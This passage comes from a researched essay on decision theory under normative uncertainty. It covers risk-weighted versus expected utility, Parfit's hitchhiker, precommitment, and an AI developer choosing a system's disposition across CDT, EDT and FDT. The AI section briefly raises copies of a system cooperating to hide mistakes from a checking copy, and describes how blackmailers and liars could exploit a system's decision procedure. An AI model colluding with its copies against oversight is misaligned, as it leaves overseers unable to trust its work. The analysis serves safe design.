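All these sums assume that both theories use the same utilities. MacAskill and colleagues defend a shared value function for CDT and EDT because those theories differ only about probabilities. EU and REU differ about how to infer utilities from an agent's preferences, so the assumption needs more support here.

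Suppose Bob values a coin flip between $0 and $100 at $25. More generally, he values a bet that pays x dollars with probability p, and otherwise nothing, at p² × x dollars. Buchak can explain this by saying that Bob values each dollar equally and has the risk function p². A defender of EU can say that Bob's utility for x dollars is √x, since the bet's expected utility, p × √x, is the utility of p² × x dollars. Both explanations fit every bet on a single prize.

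EU and REU value a coin flip between $36 and $100 differently. Under EU, its expected utility is (6 + 10) / 2 = 8, which is the utility of $64. Under REU, it is worth $36 + 0.25 × ($100 − $36) = $52. The $64 and $52 are the coin flip's certainty equivalents, the guaranteed amounts that would be equally good under each theory. If Bob must choose between the coin flip and a guaranteed $58, EU favours the coin flip and REU favours the $58.

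Certainty equivalents are one possible unit for comparing the stakes. Measured this way, each theory favours its choice by $6. We could instead set the utilities of $0 and $100 at 0 and 1 under both theories, or do the same with $0 and $25.

| Unit | Stakes under EU | Stakes under REU | Credence in REU needed to take $58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalent | $6 | $6 | 50% |
| Value of $100 | 0.038 | 0.060 | 39% |
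| Value of $25 | 0.077 | 0.240 | 24% |

With 45% credence in REU, Bob should take the $58 under the second and third methods but not the first. Averaging dollar amounts isn't neutral between the theories, because it treats every extra dollar as equally valuable, which is inconsistent with the EU explanation of Bob's choices. We also can't use the same utilities for both theories, because EU would then no longer fit the bets he makes.

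This problem is less serious for an agent whose utilities don't come from her choices between gambles. An altruist may believe that saving two lives is exactly twice as good as saving one, and be unsure only how much risk to take in saving them. She can use the number of lives saved as her measure of utility under both theories. Buchak uses the term "realism" for the view that utilities exist independently of preferences. The 90% threshold for the first pair makes most sense on this view.

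The rival view, constructivism, is that utilities are only a way of representing preferences. On this view, someone who makes the common Allais choices has no utilities under EU, because none fit her choices. If someone's preferences do satisfy EU's conditions, Buchak's representation theorem gives her the risk function r(p) = p, and the two theories agree about everything. So an agent's full set of preferences can never supply the rival stakes that the credence-weighted rule needs. Bob could have two sets of utilities only because we had not asked him about enough bets.

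### Risk aversion across theories

The credence-weighted rule is risk-neutral, so someone attracted to REU might want a more cautious meta-decision rule. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill and colleagues argue that we should maximise risk-weighted choiceworthiness if and only if the risk-weighted theory is the correct response to empirical uncertainty. They think we should treat moral and empirical uncertainty alike because people may not know which kind they have. For example, someone unsure whether a chicken is a person may not know whether she lacks a fact about chickens or a fact about what makes something a person.

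A cautious meta-decision rule can change the advice considerably. In the first Allais pair, the gamble is worth 0.9901 if REU is correct and 1.09 if EU is. Applying r(p) = p² to the agent's credences gives

W(gamble) = 0.9901 + (1 − c)² × 0.0999

which is less than 1 when c exceeds about 69%. The threshold was 90% under the neutral rule. An agent whose credence in REU is below 69% or above 90% need not choose between the two rules. If it lies in between, he is back in the regress of higher-order rules, though the values may converge.

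In Newcomb's problem, the cautious rule makes the threshold for taking one box depend on the probability p that the opaque box is full. Under the neutral rule, the threshold is a credence of about 0.1% in EDT, whatever p is. The cautious rule starts from the worse of an option's two values, and the values under CDT vary with p. If p is 0.99, the threshold is about 0.05%. If p is 0.01, it is about 3.2%, because one-boxing is then worth only $10,000 under CDT and the cautious rule gives this low figure most of the weight. Causal decision theorists say they needn't have an opinion about the contents of the box, which is true if they follow CDT alone but not if they hedge cautiously between CDT and EDT.

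The order of the calculation also matters. *Decision under normative uncertainty* (Dietrich and Jabarian, 2021) distinguishes "ex-ante" and "ex-post" versions of the instruction to maximise expected value, and shows that they can recommend different decisions and attitudes to risk. In the Allais case, scoring each option under each theory and then averaging the scores gives REU some influence. If we average the theories' values for each outcome and then take the expectation, REU has no influence, because with shared utilities both theories value every outcome identically.

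### Rita's oracle

*The Value of Normative Information* (Russell 2021) shows that uncertainty about risk makes it harder to value information about which theory is correct, such as the information that seemed to make the book from the year 10,000 worth buying. Rita can keep a sticker worth 32 or trade it for a 50% chance of a mug worth 96. She gives equal credence to EU and to REU with r(p) = p². The gamble is worth 48 under EU and 24 under REU, so the credence-weighted rule favours it by 36 to 32.

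Rita can also ask an oracle for free which theory is correct, and then do what that theory recommends. If she asks, she has a 25% chance of getting the mug, a 50% chance of keeping the sticker and a 25% chance of ending up with nothing.

| | EU | REU | Credence-weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the coin flip | 48 | 24 | 36 |
| Keep the sticker | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Ask the oracle | 40 | 22 | 31 |

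Asking the oracle is the worst of the three options under the credence-weighted rule, even though it is free. Asking loses value under EU because Rita may then keep the sticker, and under REU because she may then take the coin flip.

Russell suggests using each theory only to evaluate what happens if that theory is correct, the same method that gave the book its value of $700. If EU is correct, asking leads to the coin flip, worth 48. If REU is correct, it leads to keeping the sticker, worth 32. The average is 40, so Rita should ask. Russell shows that any theory on which learning the correct theory is never harmful must combine conditional evaluations of this kind, though it may combine them cautiously. But if learning part of the answer, such as that one of three theories is false, must always be worthwhile too, the values must be added together, which rules out a risk-weighted meta-decision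 rule.

Valuing information about theories then conflicts with valuing ordinary information. In Russell's second example, Rico can keep 23 or take a gamble. If EU is correct, the gamble pays 23 whatever happens. If REU is correct, it depends on two coin flips and pays 96 for two heads, 0 for heads then tails, and 32 if the first coin lands tails. Under REU the gamble is worth 22, so he should keep the 23. But if he could first see how the first coin landed, the gamble would be worth 24 after heads and 32 after tails. He would then take the gamble either way, which he now thinks is worse than keeping the 23. So he should refuse to look at the coin, even if he has only a little credence in REU.

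If it is always rational to look at free evidence, this is a reason to give REU no influence, and perhaps not to hedge at all. But one could also conclude that learning the correct theory matters more than learning about the coin. Russell finds the conflict puzzling and does not choose between these conclusions.

### Ambiguity and other departures from expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) discusses risk aversion along with three other challenges to EU: infinite or unbounded value, goods we cannot compare, and imprecise probabilities.

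Imprecise probabilities explain ambiguity aversion, a dislike of bets whose odds are unknown. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the known urn, whichever colour wins the prize. No single probability for red explains this, because if they thought red less likely than black in the unknown urn, they should prefer to bet on black there. Risk aversion doesn't explain it either, since the risk function r applies to definite probabilities.

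One response is to represent the agent's beliefs with a range of probabilities and judge each bet by its lowest expected value. Suppose her probability of red in the unknown urn runs from 0.3 to 0.7, and each bet pays $100. Under this cautious rule, a bet on red is worth $30 with the unknown urn and $50 with the known one. If she is indifferent under EU with a probability of 0.5, any credence in the cautious rule decides the choice in favour of the known urn, much as credence in EDT decided the choice in Empty Box. If the unknown urn pays $110 instead, EU favours it by $5 and the cautious rule favours the known urn by $17. Under the credence-weighted rule, she should choose the known urn if her credence in the cautious rule exceeds about 23%.

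Many rules for imprecise probabilities only classify options as permissible or impermissible, so they don't give options numerical scores. *Effective Altruism and Decision-Making for the Clueless* (van Capelleveen 2022) argues that uncertainty about these rules should not affect what people do. The second-order rules for handling this uncertainty turn out to be variations on the first-order rules, which strengthens the charge that it is arbitrary to ignore doubts about the second-order rules. A hierarchy of rules doesn't help when the rules disagree at every order, because then no option is permissible, even if every rule the agent believes in permits something. This is a serious problem for someone choosing among rules for imprecise probabilities, but less so for hedging between EU and REU, where the scores are numbers that may converge.

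### Whether risk attitudes are a matter for theory

Some philosophers would deny that Bob's question about how much risk to take has a correct answer. According to Buchak, the risk function describes how an agent chooses to pursue his aims, and is neither a belief nor a desire. Rationality doesn't dictate a particular risk function, just as it doesn't dictate a particular set of desires. If Buchak is right, it makes little sense to spread one's credence over risk functions as though one of them were true.

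An agent can still be unsure whether Buchak's permissive view is correct. *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) points out that her theory permits any preferences that EU permits, since an agent may have the risk function r(p) = p. But EU forbids some preferences that her theory permits. With the utilities above, EU requires taking the gamble in the first Allais pair and Buchak's theory allows it, while taking the sure million is permissible only if Buchak is right. So any credence in EU seems to be a reason to give up risk aversion altogether.

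Buchak could reply that people can't change their risk functions to suit a philosophical argument. A person who hates olives shouldn't order them just because her theory would also permit someone to love them. If an agent's risk function is p² and Buchak's theory is correct, the sure million is the better choice for him, so the stakes of 0.0099 are real and the 90% threshold applies again. The asymmetry matters only to someone who is still deciding what his attitude to risk should be.

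A different objection, which Stefánsson and Bradley make in *What is risk aversion*, is that caring about risk is just another desire. The risk-weighted theories treat attitudes to risk as wholly distinct from desires for particular things. If an agent's caution is part of what he wants, he can include it in his utilities, and there may be nothing left for EU and REU to disagree about. For example, he could count leaving with nothing after turning down a sure million as worse than merely leaving with nothing. But on the scale above, EU would favour the sure million only if this outcome had a utility below −9. He would have to think the disappointment more than nine times as bad as gaining a million dollars is good. Some people may feel this way, but many who choose the sure million probably don't.

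The popularity of the Allais choices does not settle the matter either. Ahmed remarks in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality* that a mismatch between theory and practice "may be neither here nor there" from a normative perspective. People also make predictable mistakes in arithmetic. Critics have questioned whether REU explains the choices once we treat a million dollars as the start of an uncertain future instead of a final outcome. Buchak (2017) responds to this objection in *Replies to Commentators*.

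The case for letting theory rather than taste settle how much risk to take is strongest when someone chooses on behalf of others. Bob can treat his caution as a matter of taste when he bets his own money. But a doctor might have to choose between a treatment that will certainly save one patient and another with a 60% chance of saving two. The risky treatment is worth 1.2 lives under EU and 0.72 under REU with r(p) = p², compared with 1 for the safe treatment under both. If she is unsure which theory should guide her, she should give the patients a better reason for her choice than her dislike of gambling.

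## Parfit's hitchhiker and agreement on precommitment

The rules discussed so far apply once an agent faces a choice. Sometimes she can precommit, which means binding herself in advance to a later choice. CDT and EDT agree more often about which precommitments to make than about what to do once the choice arrives, so an agent who precommits in time may not need to weigh the two theories against each other.

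### The ride out of the desert

The standard example comes from Derek Parfit. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a hitchhiker is dying in the desert when a driver offers her a ride into town if she will withdraw $1,000 there and give it to him. He cannot enforce the deal, but he detects lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. Suppose also that she cares only about her own losses, so gratitude gives her no reason to pay.

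| | Driver reads her correctly (99%) | Driver misreads her (1%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| She would pay in town | rescue, −$1,000 | no rescue, −$1,000,000 | −$10,990 |
| She would refuse in town | no rescue, −$1,000,000 | rescue, $0 | −$990,000 |

Once she is in town, CDT recommends refusing, because paying costs $1,000 and cannot affect a rescue that has already happened. EDT also recommends refusing, because she already knows she is safe and paying would only be evidence that she is $1,000 poorer. A hitchhiker who follows either theory and knows herself well can foresee, while still in the desert, that she will refuse. She cannot honestly say that she will pay, so the driver nearly always leaves her there.

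FDT recommends that the hitchhiker pay even once she is in town, because the driver's reading of her depended on the same decision procedure that she is now using. She therefore compares the two expected values in the table, and paying is better by $979,010.

Hedging between CDT and EDT is useless here, since both recommend refusing to pay. FDT recommends paying, and under the credence-weighted rule she should pay if her credence in FDT is above about 0.1%. But that answer depends on the rule, on measuring the theories' values on a common scale, and on FDT being definite enough to deserve any credence.

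Yudkowsky and Soares point out that paying the driver has the same structure as taking one box when both boxes are transparent. In each case, someone provides a benefit worth $1,000,000 only if he expects the agent to give up $1,000 afterwards. Yet many people would pay the driver but take both boxes. They suggest that the prospect of death is more vivid in the desert, or that cheating a rescuer seems immoral, and they distrust intuitions that change with the framing. This sensitivity to framing weakens both the intuition against one-boxing and the hitchhiker case as support for FDT. If people would pay mainly out of gratitude, their reaction is weak evidence about what a hitchhiker without gratitude should do.

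### Binding oneself beforehand

Suppose that before the driver arrives, the hitchhiker can sign a contract that forces her to pay. According to CDT, signing raises her chance of rescue from 1% to 99%, because it changes what the driver will find when he reads her. According to EDT, signing is evidence of rescue and raises the probability by the same amount. Both theories value the contract at $979,010. Under FDT, she doesn't need the contract, but she has no reason to refuse a free one.

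The same is true in Newcomb's problem if the agent can bind himself before the prediction. Suppose he would otherwise take both boxes. With a 99% reliable predictor, CDT then values binding himself to one box at $990,000 and not binding himself at $11,000, just as EDT values one-boxing and two-boxing in the ordinary problem. With credence c in EDT, the weighted advantage of binding is therefore

c × $979,000 + (1 − c) × $979,000 = $979,000

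whatever c is. The agent needs no survey of philosophers to find his credences. My Favourite Theory gives him the same advice as the credence-weighted rule, and so would Bostrom's parliament, since all the delegates want the same thing. Rescaling one theory's values would make no difference either. The dispute was about an act, and the two theories agree about the policy of taking one box.

A causal agent will not sign every precommitment contract. Yudkowsky and Soares describe offering her a second one, which would stop her from smoking in the Smoking Lesion case. She would refuse it because promising not to smoke cannot prevent a lesion.

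Causal and evidential agents can disagree about precommitting when it costs money. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, describe an agent who can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that fines him $2,000 if he takes both boxes. The fine makes one-boxing better by $1,000 even under CDT. Their causal agent signs if the offer comes before the prediction, while their evidential agent declines because he will take one box anyway.

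The two agents seem to disagree only because they expect to act differently without the contract. At 99% reliability, signing leaves either of them with an expected $690,000. On both theories, anyone who would otherwise take both boxes gains $679,000 by signing, and anyone who would otherwise take one loses $300,000. An agent who cannot predict his own later choice should sign unless he is more than about 69% confident that he would take one box anyway, and he can apply this rule without deciding which theory is correct.

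Followers of EDT also have reason to bind themselves. In XOR Blackmail, a homeowner who follows EDT pays when the letter about termites arrives. If 1% of the rumours are true, this costs her an average of $990 per rumour. Before any letter arrives, signing a contract that forbids paying gives her no evidence about whether she has termites, so she should pay up to $990 for it. A causal agent would refuse the blackmailer anyway, so the contract would neither help nor harm that agent.

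CDT and EDT both go wrong in Mechanical Blackmail, another of Yudkowsky and Soares's cases. A blackmailer has written a program that will publish a secret, costing her and her victim $1,000,000 each, unless the victim sends $1,000 within a day. She starts the program only if she predicts that he will pay. Once it is running, both theories recommend paying. Beforehand, both recommend binding oneself to refuse, as long as the chance that she will start the program by mistake is below 0.1%.

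Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe an agent that will play a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Before it is copied, a causal agent should bind itself to cooperate, because both resulting agents will inherit the commitment.

| Case | CDT at the time of choice | EDT at the time of choice | Policy both favour early enough |
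|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker, in town | refuse | refuse | pay |
| Newcomb's problem | both boxes | one box | one box |
| Transparent boxes, both full | both boxes | both boxes | one box |
| XOR Blackmail, after the letter | refuse | pay | refuse |
| Mechanical Blackmail, program running | pay | pay | refuse |
| Dilemma against a copy | defect | cooperate | cooperate |

FDT favours the policy in the last column both early and late.

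### Where the agreement ends

"Early enough" means something different for each theory. A causal agent must act before the prediction is made, because afterwards she can no longer influence it. An evidential agent must act before she learns what the predictor did, because afterwards her choice gives her no further evidence about it. With transparent boxes, the predictor may have filled the boxes before the agent looks inside. During that interval, EDT still recommends that she bind herself to taking one box, but CDT no longer does. The stakes are again $979,000 against $1,000, and the agent must again weigh the theories against each other.

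Evidential agents will even avoid information that would change their choice. In a variant of Newcomb's problem by Everitt and colleagues, the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing. An evidential agent would take both boxes after looking, whatever she saw, so she refuses to look. With a 99% reliable predictor, she should pay up to $979,000 to avoid looking. A causal agent is indifferent about looking, because she will take both boxes anyway.

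Precommitment also gives a causal agent no reason to act on correlations with agents she cannot influence. If she has already been copied, she has no reason to commit to cooperating with her copy, since her commitment will not affect what the copy does. She cannot influence any of the distant agents in the evidentialist's wager either. If she commits to being generous to strangers in other galaxies, she loses one unit according to CDT, however strong the evidence her generosity provides about theirs.

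In Moral Newcomb, where the boxes hold doses of a cure, CDT and EDT don't always agree about precommitment. If the altruist can bind herself before her own predictor decides, CDT favours committing to one box by 8.8 lives. EDT agrees if most of the correlated agents share her values, and she then doesn't need the wager to justify taking one box. But if agents with opposite values outnumber her allies by 1,000, at one percentage point of correlation each, EDT favours taking both boxes by about 79 lives. The two theories then disagree even about the policy, and each favours the option that the other usually favours.

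Binding oneself in advance can also cost more than it is worth. Suppose someone has a one in a million chance of ever being stranded in the desert. A contract to pay the driver is worth about 98 cents to her, so she should not spend a dollar on it under either CDT or EDT. She also cannot draw up a separate contract for every strange predicament she might meet. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the need for foresight, and often money, a serious weakness of relying on precommitment.

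A sincere resolution does not always bind an agent as a contract would. Wolfgang Spohn holds that a person has already made his choice in Newcomb's problem before the prediction, even if he has not yet considered the problem, because later reflection only reveals a view he already had. Neal objects that people can reconsider and reach a different conclusion. If Neal is right, an agent who follows causal decision theory and resolves to take one box can still gain $1,000 by changing his mind once the contents of the boxes are fixed, and a good predictor may foresee that he will.

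Reputation can sometimes serve the same purpose as a contract. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) compares modelling how another agent decides to judging them by their reputation. If other drivers will hear how the hitchhiker behaved, and she expects to need them, she has an ordinary reason to pay under CDT. She lacks this reason if she will never need another ride.

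The agreement fails most clearly in a case called counterfactual mugging. A perfect and honest predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000 only if he predicts that she would have paid after tails. The agent first hears about the arrangement when the predictor tells her that the coin landed tails and asks for the money.

Before the toss, being someone who pays was worth

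0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

and both theories would have recommended a contract to pay. After tails, the $10,000 is out of reach, and paying neither causes nor indicates any benefit. CDT and EDT both recommend keeping the $100. FDT recommends paying if it evaluates the whole policy from before the toss. The hitchhiker who pays in town has at least received what she is paying for. Here the reward would have come only if the coin had landed the other way.

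An uncertain agent can still hedge, but here her choice again depends on her credences and on how she scales the theories' stakes. On these figures, she should pay if her credence in the policy version of FDT exceeds about 2%. If she instead divides FDT's stakes by the 50% probability of tails, so that ordinary choices after tails count equally under every theory, the threshold is 1%.

### The causal agent that rewrites itself

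An agent who could change her own decision procedure would not need separate contracts. But Soares and Fallenstein explain why a causal agent would not rewrite herself to follow FDT, so the ability to self-modify would not end the dispute.

Suppose a causal agent can rewrite herself on Tuesday. One predictor examined her on Monday, another will examine her on Wednesday, and she will face both of their Newcomb problems on Friday. Rewriting herself to take one box in the Wednesday predictor's problem is worth $979,000 to her, because it affects what that predictor finds. Doing the same for the Monday predictor's problem only loses her $1,000, because that predictor's evidence is already fixed. By causal standards, the best procedure to adopt on Tuesday is therefore to take one box if the prediction uses evidence gathered after the rewrite, and both boxes otherwise. She will keep following this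 rule in later years, because under the new procedure she judges every choice by what it would have been best to cause on Tuesday.

That leaves her exposed to anyone who has an old record of her. In Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail, a researcher has a copy of a program's original source code. He can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the program pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident that the program will pay. The program can rewrite itself after he gets the code but before he decides.

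Committing to refuse seems obviously sensible, since he could work out from the code that the program would commit, and would then leave it alone. But an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) treats the copy he is studying as independent of itself. If the copy commits, he will do nothing, whatever the program does now. If the copy does not commit, he will release the virus, and the program will then do better to pay. So CDT gives the program no reason to commit. Under CDT, if the program is sure that the copy would not commit, it should even pay $49 million to avoid being rewritten to refuse, which would cost it an extra $50 million.

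Under EDT, a program that had not yet learned whether the researcher would release the virus should accept the rewrite, because accepting would be evidence that the copy accepts too. CDT and EDT therefore disagree about predictions made before the choice, even when used to choose a procedure for the whole future. A developer avoids this disagreement by settling the program's procedure before anyone can copy the code.

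### Whether a useful commitment makes the act rational

If the hitchhiker has signed an unbreakable contract to pay, she has no choice left when she reaches town. The dispute is about someone who has not signed and could still refuse to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it must also be rational to behave predictably as if one were bound. Agents who do this get the benefits of a commitment without its drawbacks. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, MacDermott and colleagues calculate that a commitment to take only one box when the million is visible raises a causal or evidential agent's expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,010. An agent who reliably acts as she would have committed to act gets the same $990,010 without a contract.

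David Gauthier and Christopher Meacham had earlier proposed theories that judge an act by the policy it belongs to. MacDermott and colleagues note that such a theory must choose a rule for responding to observations and evaluate that rule without taking the actual observation into account. One can modify CDT in this way while keeping its ordinary notion of causation. The modified theory recommends taking one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem, but it still recommends defecting against a twin, because one twin's policy does not cause the other's.

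Parfit held that it can be rational to make oneself disposed to act irrationally, so an act is not rational merely because it was rational to commit to it. MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* similarly argues that CDT can assess dispositions as well as acts. On this view, it may be best to be the sort of person who pays drivers, because such people get rescued, although paying is still the wrong act. MacAskill compares this to chess, where checkmate decides who wins, but a player who wants to win should follow rules of thumb about openings and the value of rooks.

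MacAskill also proposes Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that someone who is certain of the outcome of every option should choose the best outcome. The hitchhiker violates it if she pays once she is in town. His main example is the bomb case, in which FDT recommends taking the box with the visible bomb to save $100. MacAskill sets the predictor's error rate at one in a trillion trillion. At that rate, a causal agent offered a free contract before the prediction should bind herself to take the box that might hold the bomb, since she would almost certainly save $100. It is much harder to believe that an agent who signed no contract and sees the bomb should take that box and burn to death because she would have signed earlier.

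Abram Demski, a defender of updateless decision theory, replied to MacAskill that one should evaluate policies by the probabilities that held before the agent saw anything. He holds that a decision problem should come with an account of how agents get into it. The bomb case then includes the vast number of agents who save $100, as well as the one who burns. MacAskill objects that relying on earlier probabilities would have people order an avocado sandwich even after discovering that they prefer hummus. Demski answers that the best policy by the earlier probabilities is to order whichever sandwich one turns out to prefer, so an agent who follows the theory does use new information in ordinary cases. This answers the sandwich objection, but someone looking at the bomb can still ask why she should care about agents in situations she knows are not hers.

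Yudkowsky and Soares's deeper argument is that theories of rational choice should benefit the people who follow them. They say anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter had adopted FDT, and that it would be strange to have to hide the correct theory from her for her own good. They also think a correct theory should endorse its own use, which CDT does not do when it recommends that agents rewrite themselves to stop following it. Some causal decision theorists, including Joyce, accept this result and regard the inconsistency over time as rational.

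MacAskill replies that the theory a parent should want a daughter to follow depends on the world she lives in. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, a parent would hope she followed something else. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude cases that penalize agents for how they decide, calling them unfair, but admit they cannot yet define fairness precisely. Even if they could, a causal decision theorist could ask why success across all the situations an agent might have been in should outweigh a sure loss in the one she is actually in.

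One compromise, close to a test Gauthier suggested, is to keep a commitment only if one is still better off than if one had never made it. The hitchhiker meets this condition because she is $1,000 poorer but alive. The agent in counterfactual mugging does not meet it after tails, and neither does the agent who sees the bomb. This compromise fits many people's reactions to the three cases, but an agent who follows it gives up the $4,950 that a reliable payer could expect before the coin toss.

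The disagreement between Parfit and Gauthier matters less to a hitchhiker who can still prepare. Both sides can advise her to become someone who will pay, and she needn't know whether paying will itself be rational or merely result from a disposition that was rational to acquire. But if she made no commitment and reaches town only because the driver wrongly believed she would pay, she has to decide for herself whether paying is rational.

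## An AI developer's choice of disposition

An AI developer decides in advance how her system will act, much like a hitchhiker who can still sign a contract. The system may also face strange choices far more often than people do, because anyone who has its code can run it to find out what it would do, and thousands of copies may be working at once. Suppose the developer is unsure whether CDT, EDT or FDT is correct.

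An AI developer can ask which decision theory is correct, or which disposition (a standing tendency to choose in a certain way) would be best to build into a system. The best disposition can lead to choices that are mistakes according to the correct theory. A causal decision theorist may believe that taking only one box in Newcomb's problem is always a mistake and still build a system that reliably does so, because predictors will then put the larger prize in that box.

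### Building before the prediction

Suppose a 99% reliable predictor will examine the finished system before filling the boxes, and the developer keeps the winnings. By choosing the design, she commits to a disposition before the prediction is made. A one-boxing system is therefore better than a two-boxing one by $979,000 in expectation under all three theories, whatever her credences in them.

This argument fails if the predictor has already made his forecast, perhaps by studying the developer's published plans and earlier models. Under CDT, a system that takes both boxes is then better by $1,000. Under EDT, the developer should still choose a one-boxing design, because that choice is evidence that the predictor expected one. The same is true under FDT if he made the forecast by modelling how the developer reasons.

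The disagreement may not matter if the system can't tell when a prediction was made. Let s be the share of predictions that respond to the finished design. For a causal decision theorist, the expected advantage of a one-boxing system is

s × $979,000 − (1 − s) × $1,000

which is positive when s is above about 0.1%. So unless predictions of this kind are extremely rare, she should build a system that takes one box in all the cases it can't tell apart, and the other two theories give her the same advice.

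The theories can disagree about what a developer should build when her system will meet other developers' systems. Suppose that when two systems meet, each can give up 1 point to give the other 2. If her system will meet only its own copies, she should build a cooperator under every theory, just as for an agent about to be copied. If it will meet another developer's system, then under CDT she should build a defector, which keeps her system a point better off whatever the other developer builds. Under EDT, she should build a cooperator if doing so raises the probability that the other developer builds one too by more than 50 percentage points. Under FDT, she should do so if both developers reason by the same procedure. Under CDT, she should build a cooperator here only if the other system can inspect hers and rewards cooperators.

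All this assumes that the points measure what the developer wants. If she uses one copy of the system to check another's work, she doesn't want them to cooperate in hiding mistakes, and none of the theories gives her a reason to build copies that would.

### Where the theories agree

The table compares systems that follow each theory at the moment of choice. FDT here means the version that evaluates whole policies. "Agreed" marks what the developer should build according to all three theories, provided that the predictions, threats and offers of help are made in response to the finished design.

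| Situation | System that follows CDT | System that follows EDT | System that follows FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later predictor, opaque box | both boxes | one box (agreed) | one box (agreed) |
| Later predictor, both boxes transparent and full | both boxes | both boxes | one box (agreed) |
| Dilemma against a copy | defect | cooperate (agreed) | cooperate (agreed) |
| Threat aimed only at those who would pay | pay | pay | refuse (agreed) |
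| Promise to repay a rescuer | break it | break it | keep it (agreed) |
| Prediction already made, opaque box | both boxes | one box | one box, if the predictor modelled its procedure |
| Distant correlated agents | keep resources | help, if enough of them would help in return | help, if enough of them run its procedure |

The agreement about threats has limits. Suppose blackmailers demand a sum D and threaten damage L, and a fraction q of them threaten everyone without first predicting who will pay. A system that always pays loses D to every blackmailer, while one that always refuses suffers L from only the fraction q, so refusing is better when q is less than D / L. With the sums in Mechanical Blackmail, the threshold for q is one in a thousand, and if the demand rises to $100,000, it is one in ten.

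All three theories also recommend at least one disposition that seems terrible when considered in isolation. If the predictor in the bomb case examines the system after release and almost never errs, they recommend building a system that would take the box with the visible bomb. This is easier to accept if the developer can restore the system from a backup.

### One fixed theory

FDT is unfinished and its verdicts in the last two rows are disputed, which are reasons not to build a system that simply follows it, even though every agreed entry appears in the FDT column. A commenter on *Functional decision theory has open problems within it, but it is correct* thinks it would probably be dangerous to tell Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to do exactly what FDT recommends while decision theory is unsolved. The commenter would rather describe the properties that a good decision theory should have.

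A system that follows FDT is also open to a certain kind of liar. In counterfactual mugging, paying $100 after tails is part of a policy worth $4,950 before the toss, but only if the predictor is honest, and the story costs nothing to invent. If a fraction h of those who run such schemes are honest, and the rest always claim that the coin landed tails, a policy of paying is worth

h × $4,950 − (1 − h) × $100

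which is positive when h is above about 2%. So if the system overestimates how many are honest, liars can collect $100 each time.

An adversary can exploit the other theories' weaknesses without lying. A system that follows CDT or EDT pays $1,000 in Mechanical Blackmail to prevent $1,000,000 of damage, and one that follows EDT also pays in XOR Blackmail.

### A built-in credence-weighted rule

The developer could instead give the system her credences and have it apply the credence-weighted rule to each choice. Suppose these are 90% in CDT, 5% in EDT and 5% in FDT. Once the program in Mechanical Blackmail is running, CDT and EDT both favour paying by $999,000, while FDT favours refusing by $1,000, the sum that payers lose:

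0.95 × $999,000 = $949,050 for paying

0.05 × $1,000 = $50 for refusing

The system pays, and would pay even with 99% credence in FDT, although before its release all three theories favoured building a system that refuses. It also pays in XOR Blackmail, where its 5% credence in EDT is enough to make it do so. Hedging thus produces dispositions that no theory recommended at the design stage, because when the system chooses, it weighs the theories' recommendations about acts and no longer considers how its policy affects who threatens it.

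Hedging also allows someone to exploit the system by exaggerating the stakes under a single theory. Imagine a stranger who asks it for $1,000 of its owner's money. He claims to have made the same request to ten billion similar systems that belong to other people, whose choices will match its own, and promises its owner $10 for each of them that pays. The system gives this story a one in a million chance of being true. Paying can't affect the other systems, so CDT counts it as a loss of $1,000. Under EDT, paying is evidence of a $100 billion gift, which the tiny probability reduces to an expected $100,000. The overall advantage of paying is

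0.05 × $100,000 − $1,000 = $4,000

because the $1,000 is lost on every theory. If the system resisted, the stranger could claim a hundred billion similar systems instead.

Yudkowsky raised a general version of this worry in 2013, when he asked whether a system that hedged would be open to Pascal's mugging, in which someone extracts a small payment by attaching an enormous value to it. He suspected it would, because at least one of the theories it took into account would be. wdmacaskill replied that every attempt to take normative uncertainty into account has this problem. He added that someone who thinks the best response is a decision theory with a limit on value should also use such a limit when weighing theories.

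If the system caps the value of any outcome at $1 million, this stranger's promise adds at most 0.05 × $1, or five cents, to the case for paying. (A cap didn't stop the evidentialist's wager, but there the altruist was confident that the correlated agents existed.) The system could also assign the stranger's story a lower probability as the claimed number of systems grows. If that probability is never more than 1,000 divided by the claimed number, the promise adds at most 0.05 × $10 × 1,000 = $500, whatever number the stranger names.

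Neither measure helps with blackmail, where the threatened damage is real and the system errs by evaluating the act separately from the policy. The developer can avoid that error by applying the credence-weighted rule to whole designs herself before release.

### Only the agreed dispositions

The third option is to build in only what all the plausible theories endorse. The system would take one box when the prediction is made after its design is chosen, cooperate with its copies, keep its promises, and refuse to give in to threats that would be made only if it were expected to give in. In other cases, it would follow some cautious default, such as referring the choice to its developer or judging the options by their ordinary effects. The table compares this design with the others, using the credences above and no limit on value.

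| Attack | CDT | EDT | FDT | Credence-weighted rule | Agreed dispositions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Blackmail | pays | pays | refuses | pays | refuses |
| XOR Blackmail | refuses | pays | refuses | pays | refuses |
| Stranger with ten billion systems | refuses | pays | pays if he adds that they run its procedure | pays | refuses by default |

The agreed dispositions are still open to deception. A stranger can pretend to be a copy to get the system to cooperate. With the payoffs above, cooperating gains a point if the other party is a copy and loses a point otherwise, so the system should cooperate only if it is more than 50% confident that the other party is a copy. The liar with the coin also remains a danger, because before the toss all three theories would have endorsed a policy of paying if enough such people were honest. As in Retro Blackmail, the developer needs to settle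 the policy of refusing threats before anyone can copy the code.

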